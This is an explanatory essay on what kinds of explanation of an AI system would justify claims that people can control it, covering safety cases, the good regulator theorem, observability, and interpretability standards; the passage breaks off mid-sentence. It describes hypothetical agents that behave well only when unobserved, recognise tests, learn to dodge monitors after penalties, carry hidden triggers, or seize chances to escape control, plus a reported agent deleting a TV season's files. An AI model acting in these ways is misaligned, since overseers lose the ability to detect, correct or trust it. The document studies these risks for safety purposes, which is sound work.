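# Which kinds of explanation would establish that humans understand an AI system well enough to control it

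## What is there to explain in an AI system, and what counts as control?

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an account of why the system behaves as it does. It may be a sentence, a diagram, a program or a formal mathematical object. Developers can build and run the most capable systems without one, and many organisations already let these systems write software, make purchases and operate other computers. Anyone who wants to rely on such a system has reason to make a control claim, which is a statement that people can keep the system's behaviour within stated limits in stated situations, and can correct or stop it. Researchers disagree about what sort of explanation, if any, would justify that claim.

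### How developers make and run a language model

Most of these systems have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation arranged in layers of small units. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

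The weights, which usually include b as well as the w's, stay the same from one user to the next. The result a is an activation, a number that exists only while the network processes one input. When a person types a question, software turns the text into numbers, the layers compute their activations in turn, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

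Training fixes the weights, which start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network passages of text and compares its prediction with the fragment that actually comes next. The error, or loss, is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right fragment. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would move the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

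w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In post-training, developers then train the network further on chosen examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from people's judgments of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Developers reward outputs that look right, and gradient descent finds weights that produce them. No one writes a rule such as "never delete a customer's files" into the network at any point in this process.

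### Why the numbers do not explain the behaviour

A developer can print out every weight, and every activation for any input, and still not know why the system did what it did. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe this problem in terms of compression. Students can understand the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network and how it learns to recognise objects. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by listing its weights. Some tasks can be reduced to a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short description for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that nobody will find one for broad human-like ability either, because most of what such a network has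 learned is the detail of a complicated world.

Their examples are old, but the difficulty remains. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody can explain precisely why a model chooses certain words over others, and repeated a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives a more precise test, which is to predict how often GPT-5.6, a recent model from OpenAI, solves randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure the rate by running the model, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the network works. Physicists and mathematicians can usually make this kind of prediction, after some effort, for colliding billiard balls or the frequency of primes.

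Christiano directs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group looking for such analyses. He concludes that people who do not know why a network works do not know which changes to its input would make it stop working. He also thinks that good explanations of these networks exist, and that the networks differ from other computations only in their complexity. Lillicrap and Kording left open whether a readable description exists.

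### Four things one might want explained

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers. An agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and extra code (called scaffolding) so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The company's agent reads alerts, installs updates, restarts machines, and moves and deletes files. The risk that such an agent will delete something important is familiar. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) describes how an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

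If the server agent deletes a folder of old invoices one night, the company may want to know why it issued that command. The explanation for this single output might be that the disk was nearly full and the folder's name began with "tmp". If the agent clears out large old folders whenever a disk fills up, the company has a recurring behaviour to explain, and the explanation has to cover both the nights when the agent deletes folders and the nights when it doesn't.

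A general disposition is broader still. For instance, the agent may put finishing the job ahead of preserving anything that nobody has explicitly protected. That disposition would also affect tasks that don't involve disks. The agent might remove a firewall rule that blocks an update, or switch off a monitoring program that slows a machine down.

An explanation of the whole system would cover the model, its scaffolding, its memory and permissions, and the filters and people around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access, content filters and a chat window. The distinction matters in practice because the same model can behave quite differently in a different system.

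Even if the story about the full disk is true of that night, the company may still not know what the agent will do when an access restriction is in its way. A control claim is about the agent's future behavior, so it has to rest on something that will still apply then, either knowledge of the agent's dispositions or limits around the agent that hold whatever its dispositions are.

### What people mean by control

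Some people use "controlling an AI system" to mean predicting and limiting what it does. The company might predict which commands the agent will issue, or deny it write access to the backups. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes control over an AI's motivations from control over its options, and denying write access is control over its options. This requires little knowledge of how the agent works internally, but it does require a correct list of the ways the agent could reach the backups.

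Steering, by contrast, means getting the agent to do what the company wants among the things it is able to do. An agent that never touches a file stays well within its limits but is useless. Developers steer imperfectly, through instructions and training. Carlsmith notes that users can still talk models into misbehaving, even when the model is capable of behaving well and the developer can tell good behaviour from bad.

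Control can also mean being able to halt the agent, undo its changes and alter it so that the fault does not return. The agent has to be halted before it does something irreversible, such as wiping the only copy of a television season. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the extreme case, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its experts judged in February 2026 that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones.

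A company can have one of these kinds of control and lack the others. The agent may follow instructions well but run on a network with no off switch, or it may have a reliable off switch that nobody has reason to use until the data are gone.

### What a control claim has to state

"We have the server agent under control" is too vague to be true or false. A usable claim specifies the system, the period, and the range of situations it covers. It also states the harm to be avoided, the acceptable probability of that harm, and whether the claim still holds if the system behaves differently when people test it.

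Published claims often leave these things out. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found no definition of "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell how long the claim would hold, and the developer was working to improve some of the capabilities whose absence the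 argument relied on.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fuller claim. For an imaginary robotics company that uses a coding agent, it claims that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helps write. The agent is a specific combination of model version, scaffolding and permissions, and a change to any of these calls for new checks.

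Barrett and colleagues then divide the tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 among three causes: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for its scheming, meaning the intentional and covert pursuit of an aim the company does not share. The total is somewhat less precise than it looks, since they list as an open problem that nothing in the argument yet derives it. Still, a number is easier for critics to challenge than a word like "severe".

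For the server agent, a weak claim might read:

> This agent has less than a 1 in 100 chance of destroying customer data without approval over the next three months, on the routine jobs in our test suite, provided that it behaves in operation as it did in testing.

And a strong one:

> Over the next three months, the probability that the agent destroys customer data, disables monitoring or copies itself to outside machines is below 1 in 10,000. This holds in any situation that arises on our servers, including those nobody has tested and those in which the agent could act unobserved, even if the agent can distinguish tests from real work. At any moment, staff can halt the agent and restore the servers to their earlier state within ten minutes.

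Neither claim covers whether the agent does its job well, and either would need a separate clause to cover steering. The strong claim includes a worst-case guarantee, which is a limit that holds for every situation in the stated range. The weak claim covers only jobs like those already tested.

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 300 trials without a failure, each standing in for three months of work. For 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Simulated servers might make even that many feasible. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both, and the strong claim has to hold without either assumption.

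### When testing and use come apart

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and the situations it meets later. It can cause harm without ill will on anyone's part. Suppose the company buys a rival, and the agent inherits servers on which the command for archiving a file also erases the original. An agent with no recorded failures may now destroy data by doing exactly what it has always done. Serious damage does not require cunning either. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying bad code.

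In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training and testing because good behaviour currently serves some other aim it has. The shift that matters is then from observed to unobserved conditions. Suppose the server agent handles 2,000 jobs in three months, correctly judges one job in 1,000 to be unobserved, and does harm only on those jobs. Its test record is perfect, but the probability of at least one harmful act over the three months is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

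The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models distinguished test settings from real use more often than they had a year earlier. Barrett and colleagues do not resolve the objection that a model could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, and they rate it as serious for any argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Models' ability to recognise tests leaves open whether they would have a motive to behave differently in them. Christiano thinks it quite possible that training will produce models that seek reward by any route or hide long-term aims, but says it is not clear that it will. Carlsmith points out that a model that learned to cheat on tasks would not necessarily seize power when it could.

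### What alignment researchers want explanations for

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, can use explanations to detect hidden aims, among other things. An agent that preserves the backups because that is its job produces the same test results as one that preserves them only while someone is watching. An explanation of why each agent behaves well could distinguish them.

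Another aim is to predict behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The only direct test of whether a very capable agent would refuse a real chance to escape control is to give it one, and if it takes the chance, people may not get a second attempt. He does not think the problem is hopeless, because people trust friends who have never had the opportunity to kill them, engineers managed to land people on the moon, and an AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. He thinks AI is harder than these cases because people may be unable to judge its behaviour even in safe tests, it may work against their efforts to study it, and they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. Christiano hopes for explanations good enough to predict, for example, that a model will stop telling the truth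 once it no longer believes it is in training.

The remaining aim is repair. Suppose the company catches its agent disabling a monitoring program, penalises this in further training, and never sees it again. The agent may have lost the disposition, or it may have learned which monitoring programs report to staff. Christiano considers the second outcome a real danger of training against bad behaviour, because the model can keep seeking reward while getting better at avoiding the penalty. Either agent would pass every test the company has, and the company could not find out which one it is running by doing more training of the same kind.

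## Does control require understanding?

The company with the server agent could try to find out why the agent stopped disabling monitoring programs. Or it could leave that question open and rely on restricted permissions, good backups and more testing. Some researchers think the second approach must eventually fail, because nobody can keep a system within limits without knowing what drives its behaviour. Others point out that doctors, animal breeders and managers get by with very little such knowledge. Both sides have good examples, and much depends on what people can test beforehand and what happens when they are wrong.

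### Explaining as knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), holds that explanatory relationships are the ones people could in principle use for manipulation and control. For example, we can explain a rise in pressure in a rigid, sealed container of gas by citing the new temperature, the fixed volume and the gas law, PV = nRT. The law is explanatory because it also gives the pressure the gas would have had at some other temperature or volume. An outcome can follow from something true without being explained by it. Men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant, so it follows that Mr Jones, who takes them, won't get pregnant. But the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

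A change to X counts as an intervention for testing whether X affects Y only if any effect it has on Y goes through X. The change must also be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Woodward's example is a barometer whose reading falls before every storm because low air pressure causes both. Nailing the needle in positions chosen by a random number generator doesn't affect the storms. If patients in a drug trial find out who received the drug, hope may speed their recovery, and the trial no longer isolates the drug's effect.

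Suppose the server agent writes "freeing disk space" in its log before each deletion. The company can block the log entry and see whether the deletions continue. If they do, the entry predicts deletions but doesn't cause them. The company can also fill disks at random times. If deletions follow, it has found that full disks lead to deletions, and it can prevent deletions by keeping the disks from filling.

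Woodward calls a relationship like this invariant, meaning that it holds under at least some interventions but may break down under others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched until someone stretches it too far.

Explanation in this sense doesn't guarantee control. Astronomers can explain a planet's orbit but can't move the planet. Control comes much closer to guaranteeing explanation, because anyone who can reliably change an outcome by intervening already knows one causal relationship, which for Woodward is the beginning of an explanation. That explanation may be very thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Some philosophers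 think a good explanation must include those intermediate steps, while others think leaving out detail can improve it. So if Woodward is right, control requires some understanding almost by definition, and the disagreement is about how much it requires.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove the stronger claim that anyone who regulates a complex system must build a model of it. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

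In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). For a thermostat, S might be the weather, R the heating and Z the temperature of the room. The regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes spread out.

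The proof starts by showing that a regulator with the lowest possible H(Z) produces only one outcome in each state. If it sometimes produced z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state, it could lower H(Z) by always producing whichever is more common overall. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but a fixed choice gives the same H(Z) and is simpler. The simplest optimal regulator therefore follows a rule R = h(S), with exactly one response for each state.

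*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In one state, the regulator produces outcome z₁ or z₃ with equal probability, and in the other two it always produces z₁. Overall, z₁ has probability 5/6 and z₃ has probability 1/6, so the outcome's entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces z₁, the entropy falls to zero.

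In this theorem, "model" means only the rule h. A thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F would pass the entropy test. In some set-ups the best rule gives the same response in every state, so the regulator's behaviour carries no information about the system. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model, though they considered such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

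The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), says the good regulator paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system S, so a device that copies its input to its output would count as a model. The theorem still holds if the regulator sees only data from which S could be worked out. But it then shows only that the regulator acts as if it had worked out S, which it could do without actually working it out. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes a similar complaint. He holds that a real model must make predictions that represent things in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

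Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator must have a model. The regulator first receives data X and keeps a summary M(X). It later receives data Y, which determine the problem it has to solve, and then acts. Wentworth assumes that the regulator must act optimally while keeping M(X) as small as possible. He also assumes that the possible problems vary enough that, whenever two observations x and x′ justify different beliefs about S, at least one value of Y calls for different actions after x than after x′.

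If the regulator stored the same summary for two such observations, it would get that problem wrong. If two observations justify the same beliefs, the best actions are the same too, and storing a difference between them would waste space. Hence:

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

The summary contains, in some form, exactly the information that the first data provide about the system's state. A regulator that always faces the same yes-or-no decision needs to store much less, because it can store just the answer.

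Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make fewer assumptions but derive a weaker kind of model. They prove that whenever an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings. The beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones.

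None of these theorems requires the regulator to be a person. A family can keep its house at 20°C without understanding the thermostat. If an automatic monitor controls the server agent, Wentworth's result would put the model inside the monitor, perhaps in a form that nobody at the company can read. His conditions come closer to fitting human supervisors who gather evidence during testing, can remember only a little of it, and don't know which emergency they will face. But supervisors aren't optimal and don't have to be, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of a model they need for adequate control.

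### A variable that never reaches the output

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, describes more exactly what a controller has to know. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs over time. They call it controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. A system can have either property without the other.

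Consider a system with two internal variables, x and h. At each step the operator chooses an input u and gets a single reading y:

next x = 0.5x + u

next h = 1.2h + u

y = x

As a loose illustration, x could be the level of alarm on the staff's screens and h the damage to the backups. If x starts at 8, h starts at 1 and the operator does nothing, the system develops like this:

| Step | Reading y (= x) | Hidden h |
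|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6.19 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 38.34 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 237.38 |

The readings would be the same whether h started at 0 or at 100. Since h doesn't appear in the equations for x or y, no input would reveal the difference, however long the staff kept testing. The textbook check compares the output rule, written as a row of coefficients C = (1, 0), with that row carried forward one step, CA = (0.5, 0), where A is the matrix of coefficients 0.5 and 1.2. A two-variable system is observable only if these rows point in different directions, and here they point in the same direction.

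Yet the system is controllable. Inputs of 0.8 and then −2.4 bring x and h to exactly zero in two steps. But choosing those inputs requires knowing that h started at 1. If h had started at 2, the same inputs would leave the reading at zero but h at 1.44, and twenty steps later h would have passed 55.

With a better sensor that read y = x + 0.1h, the first two readings without input would be 8.1 and 4.12, and the operator could calculate that h started at (4.12 − 0.5 × 8.1) / 0.07 = 1. This calculation uses the system's equations, so the operator would also need a correct model. An operator who knows only that h never grows by more than 20% a step without input, and that a restart returns it to 1, can still use a cruder method, which is to give no input and restart the system every five steps. This keeps h below 2.5.

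Real machines have failed in this way. Two commenters on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on problems that people get only one attempt to solve, each give an example. One is the Mars Observer spacecraft, where vapour built up for 11 months and no sensor detected the problem. The other is the Chernobyl type of reactor. At least two people had calculated in classified reports how it could explode, and the manuals prohibited operators from getting close to those conditions. But the control system didn't display the quantity that operators needed to watch, which a computer in a separate building had to calculate, so the explanation was no use to the people at the controls.

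*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment. In one simple illustration, the state is a network's n weights and the output is a safety score, which is a weighted sum of those weights plus some noise. The weights could therefore drift in n − 1 independent directions without changing the score. Real networks are far from linear, so the textbook observability check doesn't carry over directly. Developers can read every number in a network, but they don't know which combination of those numbers plays the role of the weighted sum. An explanation might tell them.

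### Getting by without explanation

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Farmers bred cattle and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Managers run large organisations without knowing what goes on in their employees' heads. All of these people understand something in Woodward's sense, because they know that certain interventions have certain effects, and none of them needed to know how the interventions produce those effects.

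The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a given technique provides it. People usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. The server company wants to keep its customers' data, and copies on a disconnected disk may do that better than research into the agent.

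Limiting an agent's access requires some knowledge of the company's permissions software, which people wrote line by line and can inspect, rather than of the agent. Such limits are an excellent choice wherever the agent can do its job without the access it loses. Since they don't depend on explaining the agent, there is good reason to ask what an explanation is for before demanding one.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticises attempts to explain AI systems from their smallest parts. The article appeared two months after Google DeepMind cut back its work on one such method. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. In complex systems like these, many weak connections produce patterns that no single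 part displays. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, so he sees little reason to expect a readable account of every step in an AI's reasoning.

Like Lillicrap and Kording, he doubts that anyone can compress a large network into a description short enough to grasp. He adds that any such summary will leave out rare cases, which he thinks are often the dangerous ones. He would rather start with high-level patterns of activity, spread across many neurons, that researchers can identify and then strengthen or suppress. In support, he notes that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised.

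Woodward's account is compatible with most of Hendrycks's argument. The gas law explains pressure without tracking individual molecules, and a high-level pattern in an AI system would explain behaviour in the same way if changing the pattern reliably changed the behaviour. Hendrycks is therefore arguing about the level of explanation more than about whether people need one. His point about rare cases also applies to top-down descriptions, since they are summaries too and can miss the same exceptions. The weather is also an awkward comparison for control. Forecasters do well without following molecules, but they can check their forecasts every day and don't have to control the weather.

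### What makes trial and error work

Trial and error has worked well in medicine partly because doctors can compare many similar patients and withdraw a drug that proves harmful. Errors can still do terrible harm. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations after their mothers took thalidomide, a sedative first sold in 1957. Manufacturers withdrew it in the early 1960s, and governments learned from the mistake and tightened their rules.

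AI developers can repeat an experiment more easily than doctors can. Woodward points out that an experimenter can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient, which is why trials need a control group. A developer can copy the server agent, start both copies from an identical state and change one thing in one of them. That makes thin explanations easy to obtain, and a company could collect thousands of them, but they would cover only situations the company knows how to stage.

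The analogies are weaker where the subject can respond to the test. Aspirin works the same whether or not anyone is measuring its effects. Bacteria can adapt to an antibiotic until it stops working, but they don't recognise a clinical trial and wait for it to end. Employees might wait for an audit to end before misbehaving, so organisations are the closest of the three comparisons. Managers cope because auditors are roughly as capable as the people they audit and know from their own lives what tempts people. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which the overseer lacks these advantages. An eight-year-old has to choose between adult job candidates, some of whom are manipulative, and can't rely on interviews because the candidates understand the interviews better than the child does.

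### Getting it right the first time

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, thinks developers can no longer rely on trial and error once an AI system can do its own scientific research and could use that ability to overpower everyone else. Suppose a country is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator and first lets him play the part in a small town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up, and he has no army to send against a parliament. Developers can try to make an AI system believe that it could overpower everyone. To judge whether this puts the system in the same internal state as a real opportunity would, they have to rely on their theory of how it thinks, and that theory will not get a real test until the system has a real opportunity.

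Soares doesn't expect a new theory to hold up in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions in an enormous range of cases, and the only warnings of its limits were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in the orbit of Mercury. Anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. If theories normally fail in new conditions, that counts against relying on explanations as well as tests. Soares accepts this, and recommends that people stop building such systems rather than merely pause for more research. He allows that Newton's theory is good enough for putting a satellite into orbit, so how far people try to go beyond the tested cases matters a great deal.

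The history of the aeroplane partly supports the other side. Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 after losing control of his glider, and the Wright brothers set out to solve the problem of control before they added an engine. They had no adequate theory and found that the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. They flew gliders as kites, stayed low over soft sand, and had made over a thousand glides by the end of 1902. They made their first powered flights a year later. Flying was still not safe, and in 1908 Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration and killed his passenger.

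Carlsmith gives a similar account of the moon landing in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. In his view, engineers can get a complicated thing right the first time if they have practised in similar enough but less dangerous settings. He adds that developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from the attempts. Christiano also expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, and that what matters is whether people will learn enough. One participant concludes that the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of much stronger ones.

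The Wrights had good reason to expect their results to carry over, because air flows around a wing in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The company can assume something similar about the server agent, and rely on trial and error as the Wrights did, for the weak claim but not for the strong one.

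## What would an explanation have to show?

Suppose the company wants to make the strong claim about its server agent and asks the agent's developer for an explanation. The developer could send a one-page summary, a diagram of part of the network, or a file listing every calculation the agent has ever made. All three could be true, but the company would still need a way to tell whether any of them is good enough. Researchers have proposed several standards, mostly for purposes that overlap with control but aren't the same.

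### Testing the developer's understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that evaluators should examine developers as well as models. A developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model its training produced, and why. Hubinger argued that this is needed because behavioural tests reveal skills better than they reveal motives. Training a model on hacking tasks tends to bring out any hacking skill it is hiding, because hiding the skill lowers its score. But a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims already scores well, so training does not correct the pretence.

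Testers who look for such a pretence are dealing with a capable model that is trying to evade them. Hubinger thinks detecting such a model could be harder than avoiding one in the first place. He also worries that companies would have little reason to look further if passing an outside behavioural audit came to count as being safe.

Hubinger set two requirements for a test of understanding. First, it should accept any method that produces understanding, because methods change quickly and a standard tied to one of them would win less support. Developers could reverse-engineer the network, for example, or argue from how they trained it. Second, the test should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and more as models become more capable. Hubinger wasn't sure that anyone had yet understood a model that well, so it is hard to say what passing the test would involve.

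Hubinger doubts that developers would prove they understand their model by correctly predicting what it will do in new situations. People can get good at predicting a language model by getting good at predicting text from the web, which is what the model learned to do. Developers could also predict a model well by training a similar one and watching what it does, without understanding either. And success in situations that people can stage may not carry over to the one that worries them. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has published those factors, so no tester could write an input that contains them.

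In later comments, Hubinger added that a test of understanding should rest on worst-case guarantees. Suppose the server agent wipes the backups on one job in 100,000, when an alert arrives in a certain form. An explanation that leaves this out will still match the agent on 99.999% of jobs. It would pass a test that averages over ordinary jobs, but the company would know no more about the danger than it did from watching the agent work.

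Hubinger looked at some existing techniques, including causal scrubbing and auditing games. Causal scrubbing tests an account of how a network works by scrambling whatever should be irrelevant if the account is correct. In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model and another team looks for it. He also suggested asking developers to remove a fault only by deleting training data, or to explain each failure after it happens. He offered these as possible parts of a standard but left the standard as an open problem.

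### Finding, changing and certifying a mechanism

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to explain. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals only a little. With a proper debugger, the programmer notices many wrong assumptions at once. Gao would judge a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour, by whether it is both necessary and sufficient for that behaviour. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, prefers to measure progress on practical tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt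 will stop an unwanted behaviour.

Neel Somani, who works on turning parts of networks into programs that provably do the same thing, thinks this dispute persists because the field hasn't agreed on what would count as success. He proposes that researchers aim to debug a language model much as programmers debug software, in three stages: localisation, intervention and certification.

Localisation means finding the mechanism responsible for a behaviour. If some part of the network is active whenever the server agent deletes a folder, that part is a candidate, but it might accompany deletions without causing them. Somani therefore asks for a search for counterexamples within a stated range of inputs. Here, a counterexample would be a case where the agent deletes a folder while the part is inactive, or deletes no folder while it is active.

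Intervention requires more, because the company can know which part is responsible without knowing what else that part does. The part that marks folders as disposable may also help the agent decide which alerts to ignore. Somani wants a change that removes the unwanted behaviour throughout the stated range and damages nothing else within it.

A change that has worked on every input so far might still fail on the next one, so certification requires a proof that covers every input in the range. Even a narrow range can be far too large to test one input at a time. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible ten-word alerts, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years. The proof has to be based on the structure of the network, for example by showing that a certain path can never lead to a delete command unless a permission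 check has succeeded.

Somani hopes for a patchwork of proofs about a model, each exact within its own range. He doesn't ask for a proof that the model will never produce harmful output, because he thinks no existing or foreseeable method could verify a large model over its unrestricted range of inputs, even if someone could define "harmful" formally. In ordinary software, people can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, or that a patch removes one weakness without adding others, even though nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash.

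The strong control claim covers every situation that arises on the company's servers, which makes it wider than any patchwork of this kind. The company could close part of the gap with a filter outside the network that rejects any alert not in the certified format. It would still have to connect a proof about text to what happens on its disks. The same delete command can be harmless on one server and destroy the only copy of a customer's records on another. The company can't use a proof about the network's outputs to distinguish these cases unless the inputs include the relevant facts about the disk.

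### What makes one explanation better than another

Even experts can be unsure which explanation to believe. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. It took a third paper to show that both were partly right.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) tries to work out what would settle such a dispute. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. The paper first defines explanations of this kind as ones that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace the causes of the behaviour step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. "The agent deleted the folder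 to free up space" may be true, but it doesn't qualify, because it gives a purpose instead of a chain of causes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. Suppose two people work out that 25 × 12 is 300, one by adding 250 and 50, the other by multiplying 100 by 3. An account of the first person's method is behaviourally faithful to both people, because it gives the answer they both reach, but explanatorily faithful only to the first, because the second took different steps. The difference shows when something changes. If both people forgot how to add, for example, only the first would get stuck.

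These explanations cover only the model, so they are not enough on their own to control the whole system. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, "Though models may think, only systems behave". A perfect account of the agent's model could leave out a script in the scaffolding that retries every failed deletion with administrator rights.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the same two researchers ask how to choose between two competing explanations. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to collect qualities that they think make an explanation more likely to be true.

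The Bayesian tradition treats an explanation as a hypothesis that evidence can make more or less probable. Bayesians value an explanation E for its accuracy, P(x | E), which is the probability it gives to the data x already observed. They also value precision, or how much the explanation rules out. For example, "dropped objects speed up by 9.8 metres per second every second" is more precise than "dropped objects fall". Two other virtues are being plausible to begin with and tying separate observations together.

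The criteria of consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness come from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation gives to data that weren't available when people devised it. Einstein's general relativity was fruitful because it predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919.

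The nomological tradition prizes explanations that appeal to general laws, such as the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure.

The physicist David Deutsch, building on Karl Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable, wants explanations that are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth would make the same prediction if every character were replaced. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Changing the details of that explanation would change its predictions, including that Australia has winter when Athens has summer.

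Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the score

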